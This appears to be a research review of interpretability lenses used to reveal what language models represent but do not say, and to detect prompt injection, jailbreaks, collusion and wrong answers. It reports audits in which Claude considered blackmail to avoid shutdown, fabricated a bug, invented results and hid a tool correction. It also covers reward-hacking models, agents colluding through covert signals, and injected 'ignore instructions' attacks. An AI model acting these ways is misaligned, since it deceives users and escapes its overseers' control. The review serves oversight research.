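Steering experiments have been inconclusive. When Nyoma added the average difference between honest and lying activations to GPT-2 Small as it lied, the average number of correct answers on the 20 test facts rose from 7.7 to 10. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, subtracting a similar "lying" direction did not restore the true answer for any of eight facts, and adding it to honest runs produced no coherent lies. A direction that distinguishes lies from honest answers may reflect only that the situation calls for lying, and contain no information about the particular fact.

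A probe for the fact itself would be more informative. Researchers could train it on honest runs to identify which answer the model is about to give, then apply it to runs with the trigger. If it detected the right answer there, the model had retrieved the truth in a form the logit lens missed. If it detected only the wrong answer, the model probably produced the lie without first retrieving the truth.

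## What do intermediate layers show that the model does not say?

Lenses have revealed models' judgements about their situation more reliably than correct answers that the models later replaced. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and wrote that "all my pain is gone". When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, the J-lens showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" at the word "is". When it was a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the same word. These readings came before the user had made a request and before Claude had begun to reply.

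"Dangerous" is an unspoken assessment here, meaning a judgement the model represents about its situation rather than a candidate for the next word. Most of the unspoken content that lenses have found consists of such assessments, not rejected alternatives. These can still be very useful to an overseer, who would often rather know that a model represents its situation as a possible test than which word it ranked second.

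### The blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues examined a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. Claude reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail the executive.

As Claude read the emails about the affair, the J-lens readings included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the start of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the reply, they included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

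A list of readings that contains "leverage" and "solution" doesn't show whether Claude was planning blackmail, ruling it out or working out what the test was for. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude was considering coercion, but any careful reader of the scenario's emails would notice that blackmail was an option. The readings are most safely described as an unspoken assessment of the situation. They don't show that later layers replaced a draft threat with a refusal.

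The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, as if Claude had recognised the test. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", at every position in the layers where the J-lens gives readable concepts. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

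Without the ablation, Claude never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the ablation, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) and mentioned a test in 3%. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. In most ablated runs, Claude still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

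Nanda is more hesitant about this result, because the ablation may only have stopped Claude from writing certain words. Claude builds on the reasoning it has already written, so a run can continue quite differently if Claude never writes "this is a test". Deleting the same words from the output vocabulary, without changing the middle layers, might have had a similar effect.

Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs, even in the 29% (about 52 runs) where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen in the ablated runs, about four of those 52 runs should have contained an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This is only moderate evidence, since those runs may have differed in other ways. Banning the words at the output would test the objection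 directly. Ablating 28 unrelated directions would be another useful control, because removing that many could have weakened Claude's judgement in general.

### Evaluation awareness that a model never states

If a lens could detect that a model suspects a test when its text doesn't say so, developers would know which safety results to distrust. Gurnee and colleagues tried a simple score based on two words. If $L$ is the set of layers with readable concepts and $C$ is a set of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", the score at one position is

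$$s = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[\frac{\log p^{J}_{\ell}(\text{fictional}) + \log p^{J}_{\ell}(\text{simulation})}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c \in C}\log p^{J}_{\ell}(c)\right].$$

The researchers compared the J-lens score with a natural-language autoencoder, a separate tool that turns an activation into a written description. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, a grader that read these descriptions had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing awareness of a test that the output didn't mention. The J-lens score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. The score also fell on all 11 sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, and eight of the drops were statistically significant.

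The comparison shows that the two tools' results tend to agree, but it does not show that either tool is right about what Opus had recognised. The flagged positions are also very rare. With an AUC of 0.853, a threshold that caught 80% of them might also catch about a quarter of the other positions, giving roughly 160 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones.

Some of the false alarms would come from fiction. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to play a character, such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn. An ordinary user who asked for role-play could therefore look like an evaluator.

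Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a reliable label to test such scores against. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's written reasoning, but the model still added the sign.

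Telling the model whether it was being evaluated strongly changed how often the sign appeared. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94% when the model was told it was being evaluated. When the model was told it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark tested.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They built all their detectors on the original Qwen model, which had no information about what the sign meant. The table gives AUCs for readings taken just before the reasoning began. The probe is the best of ten they tried at this position.

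| Benchmark | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

With Anthropic's original word list, the J-lens was barely better than guessing. The extended list did best overall, but it was the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and selecting the best of many tends to exaggerate its advantage. The BBH figures are weak evidence about evaluation awareness because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

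Even a good detector might score badly on this test. The model may recognise an evaluation only partway through its reasoning, too late for the lens reading to detect it. Or it may have learned to go directly from the format of an exam question to the sign, without representing the idea of a test in words. The sign appeared on nearly every question from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but rarely on harmful requests, which is consistent with such a shortcut. The results are a good reason not to trust the two-word score on a new model, but they don't show that it fails on Claude.

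### A planted search result and a fabricated bug

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a model will read, in order to mislead or redirect it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor invited the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and Claude looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, Claude ignored these results and described research progress it had invented.

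Inside the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude left the results out because it had recognised them as a prompt injection. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading, and counts the case as strong evidence that the lens can suggest hypotheses.

The reading is a correct assessment that Claude did not state. It is less clear that the assessment caused the omission, because Gurnee and colleagues don't report removing the assessment and rerunning the conversation. The assessment also doesn't explain why Claude made up good news instead of saying that the results looked false.

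In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 searched a codebase for a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and didn't find one. It then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where Claude changed course, and then "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written anything that suggested deception. "Fake" stayed prominent while Claude wavered between fabricating the bug and making one more honest attempt to find one.

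Claude could clearly have written an honest report of failure. But "fake" describes the option Claude chose rather than the one it abandoned, so this is again an unspoken assessment. It is useful to a monitor mainly because the warning appears slightly before the text shows any sign of deception.

A monitor couldn't identify what was wrong from the word "fake" alone. The word referred to the scenario in the blackmail test, to someone else's claims in the search results, and to Claude's own work in the bug hunt. Only in the bug hunt was Claude about to present a fabrication as real.

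A warning can also come from the wording of the prompt. In a third audit, a tool returned an incorrect result and Claude replaced it with the correct one without saying so. The word "hiding" appeared when Claude called the tool, before the incorrect result had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word's appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Nanda calls these audits circumstantial evidence that a monitor for hidden deception could work, but he suspects it would produce many false positives.

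### Models with implanted aims

Auditors of ordinary models have no known answers to check their findings against, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task properly. Its developers first trained it on invented documents that described such tricks, then rewarded it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. They ended with safety training, which only partly removed the behaviour.

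Gurnee and colleagues gave this reward-hacking model 40 ordinary coding prompts. One asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers, with no tests to cheat on. They started the reply with "I" and read the J-lens at that word. It showed words such as "code" and "request" in a clean comparison model, and "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" in the reward-hacking model. Across the 40 prompts, words suggesting deception were common in the reward-hacking model and almost absent in the clean one.

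These words already appeared after the model had read the documents but before it had been rewarded for cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read about coding rather than an intention to cheat. Seeing "trick" in the lens at the start of a coding reply is a good reason to investigate, but it can't distinguish a model that plans to cheat from one that has read a lot about cheating. Nanda wasn't particularly impressed, because he suspects this kind of misalignment is easy to detect by other means.

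The other model had learned to seek high scores from the reward models, the programs that scored its answers during training. It believed that these programs had fixed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and it secretly catered to these biases. Gurnee and colleagues gave it prompts of three kinds, with one example of each being a request for a banana bread recipe, for the product of 17 and 23, and for a description of itself. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens. They never did in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with that aim.

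A word that appears in the intermediate layers regardless of the prompt would normally count as a default guess, but here the question is about the model itself. "Bias" has no connection with 17 times 23, so its presence suggests an effect of training. The relevant comparison is therefore with another model rather than another prompt.

Nanda was very impressed by this result because finding the same hidden aim had taken many researchers a while. But he warns that such narrow training may make a model represent its training topic all the time, which a model that acquired a hidden aim another way might not do. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

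Neither example shows a model rejecting an output. "Reward" was not a possible answer to the multiplication, and the experiments don't show that the reward-hacking model drafted dishonest code and then replaced it.

### Words that a model has learned to conceal

A model that has learned never to say a particular word is a better place to look for rejected outputs. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gave hints about its own secret word but never wrote the word or confirmed a correct guess. The word didn't appear in the training conversations either, so each version had to infer it from the hints.

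In the version whose secret word was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The probability often peaked at predictable words such as "a" or "the". To guess the secret word, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over a whole response, discarded the tokens that the model had written, and chose the remaining token with the highest average. The table shows how often different methods found the secret word in at least one of ten attempts.

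| Method | Secret words found |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% |
| Use prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Begin the reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" | 15% |
| Do the same after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |
| Have another model guess from the hints | 95% |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because five words from each of ten responses allow up to 50 guesses. Guessing from the model's hints worked much better. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect the hints to keep that advantage when a model is hiding an aim, since such a model wouldn't give hints about its aim.

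These readings come closer to being rejected alternatives than any of the audit results do. The model could say the word, as the 70% shows, and it had learned not to. But it also needed the word to compose its hints, so "smile" was probably an intermediate result, like "spider" in the question about legs. The experiment doesn't identify a later component that specifically lowers "smile".

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model to give advice that assumed the user was female, while denying that it knew the user's gender. In examples they picked for clarity, a user asked the model what their gender was, and the middle layers showed words related to "female" while the model wrote that it had no information. This time the concealed word would have answered the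 question, so it is plausibly a rejected output. As before, though, no one has identified what keeps the model from saying it.

The researchers then asked a smaller language model to guess each secret, with help from different tools. The logit lens improved its guesses, and so did sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into learned features. But writing the first words of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", worked best for all three kinds of secret. An overseer who can write the start of a model's reply may not need a lens to find secrets this simple.

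### Forced choices and unwanted thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of disagreement when they forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to endorse an outcome it had not preferred. They first asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Then they asked again and began its reply with the other option.

Right after the words "Option A" or "Option B", the J-lens strongly showed "BUT". This hardly happened when the imposed option was the one Claude preferred. The signal was also much weaker when the reply began with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about another person's preference. It was much weaker in the base model too, before the model was trained to be an assistant.

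In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for the option it hadn't preferred. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it said it had no preferences. When the imposed statement was a factual error or a wrong claim about someone else, Claude argued for it only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

"BUT" is more likely to be an unspoken assessment, a sign of conflict between the reply and Claude's earlier choice, than a rejected output such as the start of an objection. If it were the start of a correction, it should be strongest where Claude is most likely to correct itself, but it was strongest where Claude almost never did. Claude would also rarely continue a sentence with "BUT" in capitals. Strengthening or removing the "BUT" direction could show whether it influences what Claude writes next, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report such an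 experiment.

The evidence on suppressed thoughts is more speculative. The researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and repeated this with 40 concepts. Claude copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the forbidden concept appeared in the J-lens readings on nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept.

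Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as Claude's reaction to its own failure. They acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce it, since being told not to do something could bring failure to mind. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help decide between these explanations, but hardly any trials succeeded. On either explanation, "damn" is an unspoken assessment, because it was never a possible next word in the text Claude was copying.

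### False facts in a prompt

The absence of an assessment is harder to interpret than its presence. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to accept any statement in a specially marked part of its prompt. One such statement was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model like this could be useful in safety tests, for example if it could be made to believe it wasn't being tested.

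To check for disagreement that the model's answers didn't express, the researchers counted how often the J-lens showed words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the middle layers. The original model had a high count when the prompt contained a false statement. After training, the count was about the same for false statements as for true ones. The comparison isn't quite even, since the original model was processing answers that the trained model had written.

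In the original model, "false" is a clear example of an assessment that the model did not state. Its disappearance after training might mean that the trained model believed the statement, or only that it no longer represented its doubts in a form that the J-lens can read. The first explanation calls for some caution, because the trained model abandoned the false statement under user pushback more often than models trained on many documents about that one statement, even though the J-lens counts were similar.

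Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for using the statement without mentioning its source. They warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believes, which would make their behavioural measure of belief less reliable. The J-lens count was not part of the reward, so it is a more independent check. However, training a model not to voice doubts could plausibly also affect the words for doubt that the lens detects. In early trials on safety audits, the marked statements worked no better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

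### Agents that collude

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied the J-lens to groups of four AI agents, two of which had private instructions to work against the group's task. All four were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top ten readings in at least one middle layer, compared with 33 of 100 agents in the same positions with honest instructions.

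With those figures, the words would make a poor alarm on their own. If one agent in 100 colluded, fewer than 3% of the agents that triggered the alarm would be colluders. The colluders' prompts also contained instructions to collude, so the words may partly reflect those instructions. Remorse is harder to explain that way, and it appeared in 51 colluders but only three honest agents.

The study has stronger evidence from a card game in which one agent used innocent-sounding table talk to tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". At the end of the message, the receiver's readings contained words associated with the correct range in 41% to 62% of hands, compared with at most 10% for any range when the instructions were honest. Molinari and Bettineschi then swapped the J-lens directions for "HOT" and "Negative" at every position except the one where the receiver gives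 its answer. After the swap, the receiver classified 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and 2% when they swapped random pairs of words. The receiver therefore used the hidden count as an intermediate result, rather than considering it as an answer and rejecting it.

They also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. If $z_{i,c}$ is the share of concept $c$ in agent $i$'s readings, and there are $N$ agents, the score for agents $i$ and $j$ is

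$$r_{ij,c} = \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{z_{i,c}z_{j,c}} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \ne i,j}\left(\sqrt{z_{i,c}z_{k,c}} + \sqrt{z_{j,c}z_{k,c}}\right)\right).$$

For example, if "conceal" has shares of 0.04 and 0.09 in two agents and 0.01 in each of the other two, the first term is 0.06, the second is 0.025, and the score is 0.035. If all four agents had the same share, the score would be zero.

On the benchmark's main scenarios, J-PACT had an average AUC of 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. On a harder set it scored 0.519, close to chance, while the probes scored 0.729. The agents in that set had different jobs, and J-PACT had only one observation of each. For instance, two honest reviewers share concepts that a developer doesn't, and the method can misclassify this as collusion.

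### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

Models that write out their reasoning can also leave something unsaid about when they reached an answer. Li and colleagues used their logit-lens check, with its threshold of 0.3 for the correct answer, to find out whether nine open models settled on an answer before their written reasoning stated it. If $p_t$ is the probability at step $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the text has given the answer by then and 0 otherwise, the agreement over $T$ steps is

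$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = a_t\,\big].$$

If a model's internal prediction settles on the answer at step 3 of 10 and the model first writes that answer at step 8, the prediction and the text disagree at five steps, so the agreement is 50%.

Agreement averaged 61.9%, but it depended heavily on the task and fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0% of the labels went to steps where the model kept writing while the answer's probability hardly changed. They conclude that models often settle on an answer and then keep producing text that looks like reasoning.

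That definition may be too broad. A step could also qualify if the text had already given the answer and the lens gave that answer a steady low probability, perhaps because the next token was the start of a new sentence. Still, other evidence suggests that much of this text is unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence, because steps after the model has settled tend to come later, when the model has already written more of the useful reasoning.

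In most of these cases, the unspoken content is the answer the model later gives, not an assessment or a rejected output. Rejected answers would most likely appear among the 15.5% of labels that Li and colleagues call contradictory states, where the lens and the text strongly disagree. But those labels almost always occurred together with the labels for settling early, so most of them probably reflect a correct answer that the text hadn't yet stated. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a wrong answer that the model settled on and later dropped.

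## How well do detectors built on prediction trajectories work?

Detectors built on prediction trajectories have caught some attacks almost perfectly, but simpler methods that read a single layer's activations have often done as well or better. A trajectory detector measures how the model's guesses change from layer to layer, so using it doesn't require interpreting any single guess or settling the difficult question of whether a particular word was an answer the model rejected.

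### From a trajectory to an alarm

A trajectory detector starts by decoding some or all of the layers with a lens. It then reduces the decoded distributions to a list of numbers, called features. Common ones are:

- the entropy at each layer, which is high when the lens spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token dominates;
- the layer at which the top guess settles;
- the number of times the top guess changes;
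- the distance between each layer's distribution and the final one, often measured by KL divergence.

If $p_{\ell}(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$, the entropy $H_{\ell}$ and the number of changes $C$ are

$$H_{\ell} = -\sum_v p_{\ell}(v)\log p_{\ell}(v), \qquad C = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_{\ell}(v) \neq \arg\max_v p_{\ell+1}(v)\big].$$

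If the top guesses in a five-layer model are "the", "the", "cat", "dog" and "dog", the guess changes twice and settles at layer 4. Both of these features would be the same if "cat" were "bomb". Nyoma's count of distinct top guesses, which was higher when GPT-2 lied, also doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Finally, the detector turns the features into a score. A classifier learns to do this from labelled examples of good and bad cases. An anomaly detector learns only from normal inputs and gives a high score to anything unlike them. It needs no examples of attacks, which makes it useful against new ones, but it may also flag harmless but unusual requests.

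### The 2023 prompt-injection test

Belrose and colleagues tested an anomaly detector on prompt injection. They prompted Pythia 12B with questions from nine tasks, including a few worked examples in each prompt. In the attacked version, they added an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave each answer option, or the difference between the two log-probabilities if there were only two options.

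Two standard methods scored these trajectories. An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds and treats an input as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data is around an input with how crowded it is around that input's neighbours. Both methods learned only from normal prompts. The baseline, which used no lens, measured how far a middle-layer activation was from the normal ones, allowing for how much activations usually vary.

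The table shows the AUC of each detector and the model's accuracy with and without the attack. ARC and SciQ contain science questions, MC-TACO contains questions about time, and SST-2 contains film reviews. The other four tasks are to determine whether a statement is true, whether one text follows from or answers another, or whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | Tuned lens, forest | Tuned lens, LOF | Logit lens, forest | Logit lens, LOF | Middle-layer activation | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
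|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC-TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
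| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

With LOF, the tuned lens had a perfect AUC on five tasks, but so did the baseline, which uses the middle-layer activation. The tuned lens did clearly better than the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, and clearly worse on MC-TACO and SciQ. Over the nine tasks, the tuned lens with LOF had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the baseline. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two, since the baseline captures one layer in detail and the trajectory summarises many layers in a few numbers.

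Every attack also used the same wording apart from the planted answer, so a text filter that searched for that wording would have caught them all. The test is good evidence that a successful injection changes the trajectory, but not that a monitor needs the trajectory to detect one. Adding a harmless sentence in the same place would have been a useful control, since any unexpected text before the answer might also look anomalous.

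### Later work on prompt injection

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, repeated the test on GPT-2 and on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the same attack wording and the same nine tasks plus one more. On the five tasks where the original detector had been nearly perfect, the average AUC with LOF was at least 0.99 for every lens and model.

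The logit lens did as well as the trained lenses on those five tasks. Over all ten tasks, it scored 0.920 on the 8-billion-parameter model, slightly above the trained lenses. On the same tasks with the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.862, slightly below the 0.889 of the one trained lens tested there. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's large advantage in 2023 was probably specific to Pythia.

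Science questions were still difficult. On the largest model, the trained lens scored 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. This may be because the options in a science exam are different for every question, so normal trajectories already vary a lot. When the answer is always "yes" or "no", normal trajectories are more alike and an attack stands out. Failed attacks are unlikely to be the main reason, because in the median task the attack changed the largest model's answer to the planted one every time.

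Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used more varied attacks and separated those that worked from those that failed. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security firm Operant AI, hid malicious instructions in external text such as support tickets and asked two open models to process it. Of 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B and 569 against Gemma-4-26B. They compared five detectors, each adapted to the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

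- a probe trained on J-lens readings;
- PIShield, a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt;
- Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction;
- a role probe, which measures whether planted text is represented as if it were a system instruction;
- an exposure probe, trained to recognise that an agent has just read an injection.

The table gives their AUCs.

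| Detector | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The J-lens probe was never the best of the five, and on Gemma it was no better than chance at detecting successful attacks. A plausible explanation is that the J-lens mainly shows whether a model has recognised an attack, and a model that recognises an attack is more likely to resist it. The probe would then be best at detecting attacks that fail. It also used readings from the reply, so it couldn't have blocked the reply before the model began writing.

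Reading activations directly didn't always work either. PIShield missed many successful attacks on Qwen. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, probably because a model that follows a planted instruction has to draw information from it.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones by their entropy. They decoded eight layers with the logit lens and computed the entropy at each token of the prompt. Their features describe whether entropy at a given layer tends to rise or fall as the prompt continues. The features in the 2023 test instead track changes from layer to layer.

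The simplest feature is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. At about 69% of the model's depth, the average AUC over six pairs of datasets was 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Gemma-7b.

A monitor that read only the final distribution would have lost little detection performance on Qwen but nearly all of it on Gemma. Qwen's last layer scored 0.929, almost as high as its middle layer, while Gemma's last layer scored only 0.567. A second feature, which compares every pair of positions in the prompt, fell from 0.796 in Gemma's middle layer to 0.458 in its last.

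The detector failed when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resembled harmful requests. The average AUC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, so the detector tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the entropy pattern reflects how a prompt is constructed rather than whether its content is harmful. They also acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave comparisons with prompt length, trained probes and the model's output to future work.

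Other defences act on the layers directly. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, stop a model before it writes its first token if its early and middle layers treat the prompt as harmful. For each layer, they average the activations for harmless prompts and for harmful prompts that the model had refused. The layer's vote $c_i$ is 1 if a new prompt's activation is closer to the harmful average and 0 if it is closer to the harmless one. A model with $n$ layers refuses if

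$$\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} c_i > t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of layers that vote and $t$ is the threshold.

Across three models, this cut the success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak by about 85%, compared with about 50% for earlier defences. In a separate test on Vicuna and Llama 2, classifiers on the first twelve layers identified more than 80% of the harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse, and classifiers on later layers did worse. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks resemble refused prompts in the early layers and become more like harmless ones in the later layers. This is good evidence that intermediate layers can contain a warning that the output lacks. But the method compares activations without decoding them into words, so it doesn't show that provisional predictions contain the same warning.

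In a smaller test, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) bypassed the output of any layer that a classifier rated at least 70% likely to be processing a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreaks, 22 still produced harmful text. Attacks that spread their influence over many layers may escape this defence, because no single layer would reach the 70% threshold. Running fewer layers isn't a dependable defence in itself. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early exit protected a Llama 3 model much more than a Llama 2 model.

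### Wrong answers

Trajectories can also help predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested six open models on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They decoded every layer and computed the entropy, the rank and probability of the token the model wrote, and whether that token was among the few most likely. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these features whether the answer was right.

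The table shows the AUC averaged over the six models.

| What the prediction used | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens features from all layers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| The activation at the best single layer | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| The model's stated confidence in its answer | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The lens features did much better than asking the model how confident it was, but their advantage over activations is less convincing. The lens features covered every layer and token position, while the activations came from one layer at the first token of the answer. A random forest also examines one number at a time, which is a poor way to combine thousands of weakly informative numbers. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers, would have been a stronger baseline. Even with these disadvantages, the activations were more accurate than the lens features for three of the six models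 on each dataset.

*LLM Microscope* also compares the last layer with the earlier ones. On TriviaQA, the most important features were entropy and the written token's probability, both at the last layer. Yet in every model, a classifier that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUC than one that used only the last layer. This suggests that the earlier layers add useful information, but the first classifier used dozens of layers and the second used only one. The tuned lens, which was available for three of the models, was no better than the logit lens.

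Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, made a fairer comparison with a probe. They gave six models factual statements and asked for a one-word verdict, "True" or "False". At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the scores of six words: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". A small neural network then predicted from these scores whether the statement was true. The probe was a network of the same design that read the full activation at the layer where it worked best. Both networks were trained on five subject areas and tested on a sixth.

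| Model | Model's own verdict | Probe on activations | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

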